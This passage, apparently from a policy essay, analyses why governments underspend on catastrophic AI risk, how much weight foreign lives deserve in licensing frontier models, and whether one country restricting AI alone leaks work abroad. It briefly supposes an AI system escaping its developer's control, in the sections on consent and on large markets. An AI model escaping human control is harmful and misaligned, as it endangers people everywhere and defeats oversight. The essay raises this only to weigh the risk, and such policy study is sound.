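Shulman and Thornley recognise that self-interest has a limit for the United States too. They imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious figures it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would not pay for it alone. A coalition could still benefit by splitting the cost. Two countries of American size and wealth would each pay $500 billion for a benefit worth $646 billion.

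The gap between national and global interest is wider for measures with small effects. Suppose a safety rule lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in a million and costs Americans $10 billion. In expectation, it saves about 183 American lives, worth $1.3 billion at $7 million each, so it fails a cost-benefit test that counts only Americans. Worldwide, it saves about 5,000 lives, worth $35 billion at the same value per life, so it passes a test that counts everyone.

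That second figure falls if analysts use a lower value of a statistical life in poorer countries, where people can afford to pay less for safety. Lashkari cites studies in which this value rises by about 0.5% to 1% for every 1% rise in income. Suppose average income outside the United States is one-eighth of the American level, which is roughly right at market exchange rates. The table shows the rule's benefit before discounting.

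| Value of a life abroad | Benefit of the rule | A $10 billion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the US, $7 million | $35 billion | passes |
| Rises half as fast as income, $2.5 million | $13 billion | passes |
| Rises in line with income, $0.9 million | $5.5 billion | fails |
| Not counted | $1.3 billion | fails |

The rule breaks even at about $1.8 million for each foreign life. If the benefit came only after ten years and analysts discounted it at 7%, every figure in the table would fall by about half, and the rule would pass only in the first row. How much of the harm a national regulator overlooks therefore depends partly on a moral judgment about how to value lives. Americans suffer about 4% of the harm if every life has the same value, but 23% of it in dollar terms if values follow income, which would bring their government's self-interest much closer to the world's.

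The same figures apply to a regulator deciding whether to permit a new AI system. Suppose its release would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss of American lives is valued at $1.27 trillion before discounting, so a purely selfish American regulator would refuse unless Americans gained more than that. This standard would block many dangerous systems but allow some of the most lucrative ones. If Americans receive 40% of the gains, as in the earlier illustration, the regulator would approve the system once it was worth about $3.2 trillion to the world. A world regulator would require a gain of $35 trillion if all lives count equally, or $5.5 trillion if their value follows income.

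### Why governments do less than self-interest justifies

Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending on catastrophic risk from AI is less than $100 million a year, about a tenth of what their programme would set aside for it. Indifference to foreigners cannot explain a government neglecting measures that would benefit its own citizens. Short-term thinking, disbelief in the risk or domestic politics must explain at least that part of the shortfall.

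Pandemic funding is the best evidence for this diagnosis. Covid-19 killed over a million Americans, so it is hard for the government to claim it doubts the risk, and the domestic benefits of prevention would cover the cost. Yet Shulman and Thornley report that American funding to prevent pandemics has risen little since. Congress included about $2 billion of new money in one act, but dropped another $2.7 billion when it turned a larger bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

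They offer several explanations. People find it hard to grasp how likely a global catastrophe is or how large it would be. The few who campaign for a safer world bear the burden while everyone benefits, so citizens free-ride on one another much as countries do. Politicians gain few votes by working on a danger that most voters have not heard of. According to the theory, a state can force its citizens to pay for a public good, but somebody must first persuade the state to provide it.

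Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, add two reasons specific to extinction. People often dismiss a risk that has never materialised as speculative, however large it is, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to correct them. People who accept the risk may become more impatient, because they are less sure of living to enjoy future benefits. Parents can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. In the simplest version of their model, a family line of constant size discounts the future at exactly the yearly probability of extinction.

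Impatience that comes from the risk itself is probably a minor cause of underspending at the risk levels discussed here. A 1.85% risk per decade is about 0.19% a year, which lowers the value of a benefit ten years away by less than 2%. The official 7% discount rate lowers it by about half. Disbelief in the risk has a much larger effect, since a government that puts the probability at zero will spend nothing.

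Rivalry is harder to classify, because a government caught in a race may understand the danger and care about its own citizens. In Gilson's article, Jones says AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each reasons that the others will race whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to very capable AI and finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rivals keep racing even though the expected result, including the harm from catastrophe, is negative for them. In this region, countries would take risks that they would avoid out of self-interest alone if they could all be sure of stopping together.

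Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the excess risk comes from rivalry and how much from ignoring harm to others. In his model, a catastrophe at any of three competing AI companies destroys the stakes of all three, but each company counts only its own loss and also wants to reach the commercial prize first. In his main scenario, the companies pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research effort, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4%. When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90% of the gap in risk disappears. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% in a scenario where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

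These percentages are weak evidence about countries. Gan studies companies, and he takes the risk and speed from an illustrative scenario. He also sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces the speed he assumed, which attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces don't explain. But his distinction matters for policy, because an agreement on speed could help even governments that care only about their own people.

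If governments neglect catastrophic AI risk mainly because they doubt it or have short political horizons, better forecasts and a requirement to do cost-benefit analysis could bring large improvements without a treaty. At present levels of spending, most of the early gains would probably come from such domestic measures. The neglect of foreign harm matters more once a government has taken the precautions that serve its own people.

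## The case that governments may put their own citizens first

Some precautions against AI catastrophe are worth taking for the world as a whole but not for any single country. A government that declines to take them is not misjudging its own interests, so the objection to its choice must be moral. Partialists hold that a government may, and perhaps must, give its own citizens' interests more weight than those of foreigners. Cosmopolitans hold that everyone's interests count equally, wherever they live. Philosophers have mostly debated this in the context of foreign aid and the distribution of wealth. AI regulation raises the different question of whether a government may count foreign lives for less when it permits an activity that could end them.

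### Reasons to favour compatriots

Officials in a democracy act on behalf of the people who elect them and can remove them. An official who gives up a large national gain to protect foreigners resembles a trustee who gives part of a fund to strangers. The trustee has no right to give the money away, even if the strangers need it more. Taxes strengthen the point, because the state takes them by force and justifies this by what it does for its citizens. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo as an uncritical defender of this view. Cardozo wrote that a state deciding how to use its own money "may legitimately consult the welfare of its own citizens".

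Another argument appeals to personal ties. Parents owe their own children more than they owe other people's, and the philosopher David Miller extends this idea to nations, whose members share an identity and recognise duties to one another. *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?* (Abizadeh and Gilabert, 2008) examines Samuel Scheffler's view that some relationships are valuable in themselves and create responsibilities that do not derive from any more general duty. On this view, a government that treated its citizens no differently from other people would overlook morally important ties.

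Another argument is reciprocity. Citizens obey the same laws, pay for the same courts and armed forces, and may have to fight for one another. Because the state compels these contributions, it owes citizens a say in how it provides public goods and a fair share of the benefits. Foreigners carry none of these burdens. Reciprocity also matters between governments. If every other government favours its own people, the citizens of an impartial government are the only people whom no government puts first.

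John Rawls's theory of international justice leaves room for partiality. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) treats peoples, rather than individuals, as the parties to a fair international order. Well-off peoples must help societies that are too burdened to govern themselves decently, but the duty ends once those societies can do so, even if they remain much poorer. Both Rawls and Miller accept basic human rights that hold across borders, so neither thinks a government may do whatever it likes to foreigners.

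### Reasons to count everyone equally

Cosmopolitans start from the fact that nobody chooses where to be born. The legal scholar David Dana collects several statements of the position in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* (2010). Charles Beitz denied that national boundaries have fundamental moral significance, and Thomas Pogge compared nationality to race, gender and social class, which people also acquire at birth. If they are right, a regulator needs as good a justification for discounting a death because of the victim's nationality as for discounting it because of the victim's sex.

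Strict impartiality has uncomfortable implications for how we treat our families. In the eighteenth century, William Godwin imagined that your mother and a great public benefactor were trapped in a burning house and you had time to save only one. He thought you should save the benefactor. Few people have agreed with him, and critics now use the story against impartial theories.

Goodin avoids Godwin's conclusion by deriving special duties from general ones. Everyone on a crowded beach has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds of people dived in, they would get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard then has a special duty to the swimmer, although her bond with him is no closer than anyone else's. Goodin thinks states have the same kind of duty to their citizens. Everyone may be better off if each government looks after a particular group of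 people than if all governments try to look after everybody.

This defence of partiality has built-in limits. Goodin argues that people whose state cannot or will not protect them become the responsibility of all states, just as a hospital patient accidentally left off every doctor's list becomes the responsibility of all the doctors. He was thinking mainly of refugees, but the reasoning also applies to AI. Most governments cannot inspect or stop a developer in another country, so they cannot effectively protect their citizens from this danger. Goodin also thinks that a state may press its own citizens' claims strongly only if foreigners have capable advocates too, much as lawyers may fight hard for their clients because the other side also has a lawyer. He concludes that giving compatriots priority is often wrong in the present world, and perhaps ordinarily wrong.

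Goodin also doubts that reciprocity explains whom states favour. Many countries deny foreign workers the full benefits of membership even though they contribute a great deal. The same countries give those benefits to citizens with severe disabilities who will never contribute as much as they receive, and most people think this is right. Goodin reads Miller as showing only that institutions should respect national feelings where people have them, not why people should have them. A partialist can reply that Goodin's own account wrongly makes the duty to compatriots depend on administrative convenience, so the duty would vanish if some other division of labour worked better.

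### Failing to help and causing harm

The arguments for partiality so far mostly concern whom a government should help. A trustee's duty not to give the fund away doesn't permit robbing the neighbours to enlarge it. Pogge has argued that special ties can increase what people owe their associates but cannot reduce the basic duties they owe to everyone else. On this view, a government may spend far more on its own poor than on foreign aid, but that doesn't entitle it to endanger foreigners.

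This reply relies on a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Liu says that philosophers who think some acts are wrong whatever their results tend to accept the difference, while those who judge acts by their results tend to reject it. Liu thinks the second group can accept it too.

Goodin found that international law treats foreigners better than citizens in several respects. A state may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners. It may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory and let factory fumes injure people who live nearby, but it may not harm people in another country by damming a shared river or letting fumes cross the border. It may also cap the damages that a manufacturer must pay its citizens, but it cannot apply that cap to damage abroad. In Goodin's example, American law limited the liability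 of nuclear reactor operators to $560 million, but if a reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit for Canadians.

Goodin considers two explanations for this pattern. The first is the reciprocity argument again, which treats a country as a mutual-benefit society. Members may have to accept occasional losses because the same arrangements benefit them over time, while outsiders have no claim on those benefits and so should not bear the burdens. He rejects this model because it does not match whom states actually include as members. On his own account of assigned responsibility, a state may ask its citizens for occasional sacrifices as part of looking after them all, but it does wrong if it injures people in another state's care. On either explanation, a country that keeps most of the gains from an AI system has no right to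 impose the risk on other countries.

Goodin admits that the law is an imperfect guide to morality, and he relies heavily on mid-twentieth-century textbooks. A sceptic could also say that these rules protect the sovereignty of states rather than the people in them. Either way, the rules don't support the idea that a government may ignore damage abroad because foreigners are not its responsibility.

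The difference between helping and harming has a surprising effect on the earlier example, in which a purely national regulator would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe and a world regulator 1%. Now suppose the host country's regulator thinks it has no duty to bring foreigners benefits but must count harm to them in full. It compares its own country's gain of $0.4 trillion with the whole $100 trillion loss, and its limit is

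*p* < 0.4/100 = 0.4%.

This view is stricter than the world regulator. At a 0.5% risk, a government following it would refuse a system from which people abroad expect to gain $0.6 trillion and lose $0.48 trillion. A cosmopolitan would object that this protects foreigners from something that is, on balance, good for them. The two views set different limits on risk, but both limits are far below 10%.

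### Licensing a frontier model

Private companies build most frontier models, so a government that licenses one could say it only failed to prevent somebody else's risky act. Goodin's examples count against this defence, because many factories are private too, and the rule he cites forbids a state to let their fumes harm people across the border. The government also takes an active part when it grants a licence, because it declares the release lawful and its police and courts protect the company from anyone who tries to stop it by force.

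The defence is stronger for a government that has passed no law on frontier AI and approved nothing. But the usual examples of allowing harm involve a bystander who fails to help when others could. Here, only the host state has legal power over a developer on its territory, and it can refuse entry to other countries' inspectors. In Goodin's terms, it has become the lifeguard and closed the beach to other rescuers. A government has an even weaker excuse if it funds the model, supplies its computing power or orders it for the armed forces, because it then helps to create the danger.

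A duty never to impose any risk would be unworkable, since even an ordinary flight might crash in a neighbouring country. The duty has to specify either a tolerable level of risk or a standard of care, and the no-harm rule in international law requires due care. Most people accept the risk from aircraft because it is small and because nearly every country both causes it and benefits from air travel. These reasons apply less well to frontier AI if a few countries create most of the risk.

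Consent could make a larger risk acceptable. Goodin notes that his rules describe how states must treat foreigners when no treaty applies, and that a treaty may permit worse treatment. Governments can also consent case by case. Dana mentions that American companies could lawfully export pesticides banned at home. The practice was controversial, but the importing country could at least refuse the shipment. A government that lets its citizens use a foreign AI model likewise accepts some risk on their behalf. It has no such choice about an engineered pandemic or a system that has escaped its developer's control. Since each government can consent only for its own people, a risk to everyone would need the agreement of nearly every state, and any of them could withhold it to demand large concessions.

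Some philosophers replace actual consent with the terms people would accept if they chose fairly. Dana describes a version in which nations choose rules without knowing how rich or vulnerable they will be. Nations that also did not know whether they would host the leading AI developers would have little reason to let hosts take ten times the level of risk that is best for the world.

Compensation cannot simply replace consent. Goodin points out that a state may take a citizen's property for public use if it pays, but may not take a foreigner's on the same terms except in an extreme emergency. Payment after a catastrophe also could not compensate the people it killed, and the damage could exceed what the developer or its government could pay.

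Paying other countries in advance works better, for example with cheap access to the system or a share of the revenue. If the probability of catastrophe in the example is 0.8%, the host country expects to gain $368 billion and the rest of the world expects to lose $168 billion, so the host could cover the others' expected loss and keep $200 billion. At a 5% risk, the others' expected loss is far larger than the host's expected gain, so no payment could satisfy both. Advance payment can leave every country no worse off in expectation only if the system passes the world regulator's test. A host that had to compensate other countries in advance would therefore stop where a world regulator would, even if it cared only about its own citizens.

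### Letting citizens decide how much foreigners count

Regulators need a value for foreign lives, but American practice has not supplied a consistent one. *Conclusions on the Symposium on Foreign Life Valuation* (Rowell, 2015) describes a survey of that practice by Rowell and her fellow legal scholar Lesley Wexler. They found that most domestic regulation valued foreign lives at zero, the military treated foreign combatants wounded in its operations equally with Americans, and disaster aid fell in between. They could find no principle behind these differences, and in many cases it was hard to work out what value an agency was using.

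In *Valuing Foreign Lives* (2014), Rowell and Wexler avoid choosing between partialism and cosmopolitanism. They suggest that the best default is for governments to spend domestic resources on protecting foreigners according to how much their own citizens are willing to pay for it. This respects the democratic mandate, because the government acts on no more concern for foreigners than its voters have.

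Dana had already argued for a similar approach on economic grounds. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to count whatever people value, including things that others think frivolous. If Americans would pay to prevent deaths abroad, then they lose something when foreigners die, and an analysis that leaves this out misstates the cost to Americans. Posner and Sunstein reach the same conclusion in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), without deciding whether governments owe foreigners anything directly. Dana reports that the two had earlier thought the amounts Americans would pay were probably too small to be worth estimating.

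Dana ran two internet surveys on how much people would give to help protect a threatened city at home or abroad. About 400 people read that a heat wave threatened several thousand residents of an unnamed city, and that a reputable charity needed a little more money to move them. Another 270 or so read about a historic city that would flood unless a charity could pay for levees. Each person saw one version, set in the United States or in a particular foreign region, and chose a range for how much they would give. In every version, at least 65% said they would give $1 or more. The most common answer was between $10 and $50 for an American city and, in five of the seven foreign versions, between $1 and $10.

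The evidence is too thin to support Dana's conclusion that Americans value foreign and American lives equally or nearly so. Only 66 to 85 people answered each version, so the surveys could easily have missed moderate differences. Nearly 90% of the respondents were white, and none of them had to pay. Dana's more cautious conclusion is that respondents valued an American life or city at no more than 50 times a foreign one. Dana also cites an estimate from foreign aid spending that implies a ratio of eight to one.

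That range is too wide to settle many decisions. The earlier $10 billion safety rule breaks even when a foreign life counts for about a quarter as much as an American one, so it passes if Dana's equal valuation is right and fails at one-eighth. In the licensing example, giving all foreign gains and harms a weight of one-eighth cuts the host's excess tolerance for risk from tenfold to about threefold, while a weight of one-fiftieth cuts it only to about sevenfold.

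The method also has a moral gap, because the surveys measured what people would give to rescue strangers, whereas a licensing decision may put those strangers in danger. Rowell and Wexler report that the philosopher Colleen Murphy raised this kind of doubt, asking whether willingness to pay reflects the morally important differences among duties. People might pay more to avoid being responsible for deaths than to prevent deaths they had no part in, but a regulator would have to survey them separately to find out. The method would also put no value on the safety of a foreign population that citizens cared nothing about. Respondents in Dana's surveys tended to favour Europe over other foreign regions, which suggests that the problem is real. Posner and Sunstein themselves say that the main reason to protect others is not the distress their suffering causes onlookers.

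Jonathan Masur argues in *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives* that no fixed value for foreign lives will work, even for a government that has decided all lives are equal. His example is climate change, where one country's regulation can achieve little unless others join in, so the value that saves the most lives is the one most likely to persuade them. If the United States acts as though Chinese and Indian lives count for nothing, those countries may see that they need a treaty to protect their people. Giving foreign lives equal weight may work better by showing good faith, and sometimes it may be best to keep the value secret. But secrecy tends to unravel, because foreign governments will assume that a hidden value is low.

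Masur's argument applies to AI most directly when several countries host developers and each wants the others to restrain theirs. It is weaker where a host can reduce the danger from its own developers by acting alone. The argument is also about bargaining, and a government can decide how much foreign lives matter while still choosing its negotiating position case by case. Rowell accepts that openness can cause diplomatic trouble, but replies that when agencies are secretive out of habit, there is no reason to expect them to be secretive specifically when secrecy helps.

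### Conclusions that hold on each view

No view considered here supports giving foreign deaths zero weight. Even a government that owes foreigners nothing has to count its own citizens' concern for them. The surveys are weak evidence of how large that concern is, but they make it very unlikely that it is zero.

The stronger claim, that a host country should give substantial weight to deaths abroad when it licenses a dangerous system, follows from two opposed views. Cosmopolitans who see no moral difference between harming and failing to help count foreign lives equally in both cases. Partialists who see a difference may favour compatriots when they distribute aid, but they recognise a duty not to harm outsiders. Rejecting the claim requires either denying that this duty extends to foreigners, or combining strong partiality with the view that licensing a risk is only a failure to prevent it.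 The second position is coherent, but it treats the host state as a bystander to an activity that it has authorised and that no other state can lawfully stop.

Cosmopolitans and partialists still disagree about how much a country should do to reduce dangers it did not create. Suppose a small country with no frontier developers could pay for research that makes other countries' models safer. A cosmopolitan gives the lives at stake abroad the same weight as those at home. A partialist may treat the payment as aid and let the country spend the money on its own hospitals instead.

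## The case for and against one country restricting frontier AI alone

If one country restricts AI development without matching commitments from others, whether from self-interest or from duty to foreigners, developers elsewhere may build the same systems anyway. Leakage is the part of the restricted activity that shifts to countries without the restriction, either because a company takes its work abroad or because foreign rivals catch up while the restricted companies wait. Opponents of such unilateral restrictions expect so much leakage that a restriction would be useless or even harmful, while supporters think frontier AI is unusually hard to move.

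### When a restriction backfires

A one-line formula shows what the two sides disagree about:

net risk cut = *D* − *ℓ* × *d* × *D*.

Here *D* is the risk that the restriction removes at home, *ℓ* is the share of the stopped activity that reappears abroad, and *d* is how dangerous that activity is abroad compared with at home. The restriction lowers total risk only if *ℓ* × *d* is less than 1. For example, if the activity is twice as dangerous abroad, the restriction helps as long as less than half of it moves there.

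The table shows two invented cases. As in the earlier illustration, a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and the host country would bear 4% of that.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic cut in risk | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
| Leakage | 30% | 80% |
| Danger abroad relative to home | 1.5 | 2 |
| Risk added abroad | 0.45 points | 1.6 points |
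| Net change in risk | falls 0.55 points | rises 0.6 points |
| Effect on expected harm to the world | $550 billion less | $600 billion more |
| Effect on expected harm to the host | $22 billion less | $24 billion more |

In the unfavourable case, the host gives up the gains from the activity and its own people end up in more danger. Even in the favourable case, leakage lowers the maximum a purely selfish host would pay for the measure from $40 billion to $22 billion.

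The relative danger abroad could be well above 1 or below it. It is higher if foreign developers take fewer precautions or publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone run the models and remove their safeguards. It is lower if foreign developers are behind, since less capable models can do less harm.

The formula also leaves out time. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours expects China to match the most powerful American systems about six months after they appear. If a restriction only postpones a danger, its value depends on what people do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, says he thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger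 ones. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of why a careful developer might lose. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everyone. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

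Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also runs a little more risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the two effects balance:

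*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*).

When *μ* (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) and *e* (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, both take full precautions. Danger therefore grows with the number of teams and their hostility, and it shrinks when skill matters more than risk-taking.

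Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. The leading team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, setting its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. With two teams and the same values as before, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

The paper does not cover a law that binds only the leader, but its assumptions are enough to work out the effect of one. Suppose there are two teams, the leader is ahead by 0.3, *e* is 1 and the rival knows what the law requires.

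| Safety the law requires of the leader | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 | Rival | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.6 | Rival | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1 | Rival | 0.7 | 30% |

A modest rule is the most harmful, because the rival can overtake the leader by dropping nearly all its own precautions. A very strict rule holds the leader back so much that the rival can be careful and still win. This result depends on the rival fearing disaster as much as the leader does, which many opponents of unilateral restriction doubt. The leader's government would also dislike every case in which the rival wins. The model therefore supports the fear of losing a race, but it does not show that restricting the leader always raises the risk.

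### The most optimistic decider

One country's caution may fail even without competition. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group of decision-makers who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can act alone. They show that if each relies on its own judgment, someone will act more often than is best.

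Suppose releasing an AI system would do more harm than good, and five host countries each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them permits it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The most optimistic government determines the outcome, however well the other four judge. If one of the five binds itself never to permit the system, the chance falls only to 34%. But if there are only two hosts, one country's commitment cuts the chance from 19% to 10%. Acting alone therefore cuts the risk by a much larger proportion when few countries could host the system.

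The curse is weaker than these figures suggest, because governments that read the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it mostly affects decision-makers who ignore the chance that they are wrong. A government that asks why everyone else has held back will be slower to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that decision-makers conform more to the group's judgment, but, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out, they concede that history does not clearly support this advice. People who acted against prevailing opinion have often been right.

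### What a careful leader might lose

Opponents also argue that a leader can shape how others behave. In a paper on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. Amodei makes a similar argument about companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new hires who were attracted by one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in it too. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works better for the company in the lead. He rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

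According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts. Leavy (2026) called Amodei's proposals a gift to China in the title of his reply.

Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that a company that races to set a good example draws others into the race. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what a lead is worth. A small advantage in AI models may not become a military advantage if a country lacks factories, energy and engineers.

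In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against dropping safety rules to win the AI race. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads disappear that fast, he argues, a little extra speed is not worth giving up lasting safeguards. But fast catch-up also supports the opposing view, since rivals that close a gap within months could take the lead soon after a country slows down. Abiri's other argument avoids this problem. He thinks well-designed rules often do not slow companies much, because they reduce uncertainty and attract investment. If he is right, companies have little reason to move their work to countries with looser rules.

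### Chips and copying

Whether rivals abroad could continue the restricted work depends largely on computing power. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that the companies building frontier models and supplying their chips and data centres are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. A restricted project cannot simply move to a third country that lacks the hardware.

China has far less computing power than the United States. An analysis quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will supply only 4% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies also have less money to invest. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion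 in three years. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone.

*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the most detailed estimate of the effects of an American slowdown. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It attributes the smaller gap to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and estimates that this narrows the gap by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies gain somewhat more than that from being behind, because they can also buy training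 data more cheaply once it is a few months old and learn which techniques worked.

Restrictions therefore have two effects that a simple picture of a race leaves out. First, each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so giving up a large share of computing power shortens the lead by a smaller share. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by about three months. A rule that halved American companies' computing power for training would then cut the 13-month lead to about ten, before counting what China gains by copying. Second, slowing the leader also slows its followers. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to copy it, and the gap between them might change little.

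In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought uses a lower ratio, nine to one, which corresponds to about ten months on the scale above. He still concludes that moderating the pace may slow the United States little or not at all overall. He writes that the argument could fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, if controls on chip exports broke down, or if the United States misjudged its margin and lost the lead by accident.

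Chinese developers have already got around export controls by smuggling chips and renting American computing power in foreign data centres, according to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's argument. Amodei therefore wants any domestic rules to come with chip controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. In the formula, export controls reduce *ℓ*.

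Copying is also getting harder. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If this lasts, followers will fall further behind, giving the leader more room to slow down. But slowing the leader will then no longer slow the followers much, so each month of delay will shrink the lead by closer to a full month. Copying may not stay this hard, because coding models still show users the code they write and the steps they take, and copiers can train on those.

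### Large markets and signals of restraint

A country without frontier developers has little to restrict at home, but it can set conditions for selling to its people. Companies may follow a large market's rules everywhere if making one compliant product is cheaper than making two versions. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect", because companies around the world have adopted some European Union standards in this way. Chatham House says that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI" and that many governments expected to copy the EU have turned elsewhere. Most major AI companies have nevertheless agreed to the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Conditions on sales are also a weak tool against dangers that arise before a product goes on sale, such as an AI system escaping control during training.

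In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri argues that companies can move to the laxest country if governments' rules differ, but that harmonising rules is hard when interests diverge. He expects this to push countries with similar interests towards forming clubs with common rules. A club is less exposed to such moves than a single country because it covers more of the places companies could move to.

Restraint by one country might also persuade others to follow. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the United States need not wait for China to be cautious, because China already regulates AI. Companies there must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering an AI service to the public, and they had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. This is evidence that an AI industry can grow quickly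 under regulation, but it is weaker evidence that China is cautious about catastrophic risk. The requirement applies to public services, so it does little to govern training or use inside a company, and it is partly meant to control political content.

A signal works only if the other side sees it as a sacrifice. American supporters of slowing down usually promise that the United States will stay ahead, and Beijing may reasonably conclude that it is being asked to accept second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that would make its second place permanent, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement. In a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that calling China a "grave danger" makes talks harder and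 suggests stressing what both sides stand to lose. It would also be hard for the United States to check whether China had responded in kind. Chatham House says China cannot accept rules that would give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models.

The prospect of AI development moving abroad doesn't matter to a government that mainly worries about an accident in its own laboratories. By Shulman and Thornley's method, cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.27 trillion to Americans before discounting. If development moving abroad cancelled half of that cut, the remaining benefit would still justify a very expensive rule.

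### Different restrictions leak differently

The formula assumes that risk at home falls only because activity stops, but many rules make an activity safer while letting it continue. Suppose American development carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and compulsory audits cut the danger of the work by one-fifth but drive 2% of the work abroad, where it is twice as dangerous. The risk at home falls by about 1.1 percentage points and the risk abroad rises by 0.2, for a net cut of about 0.9. A ban that achieved the same domestic cut by stopping work would push much more risk abroad.

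The ratings in the next table are rough judgments.

| Restriction | What could leak | Likely leakage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Very little, since it costs companies little | Low | Companies may disclose dangers without reducing them |
| Audits and outside evaluators | Some work, if audits cause delay | Low to moderate | Auditors may lack access or skill |
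| Limits on release | Customers, who can switch to foreign models | High for customers, lower for development | The developer still has the system and can use it internally |
| Training pauses | The lead, as rivals catch up | Rises with the length of the pause | The advantage may be lost for good |

Disclosure may have a drawback unrelated to leakage, because teams in the race model take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. A rule requiring companies to publish their safety measures would avoid this problem, but it might arise if they also had to publish the capabilities of unreleased models.

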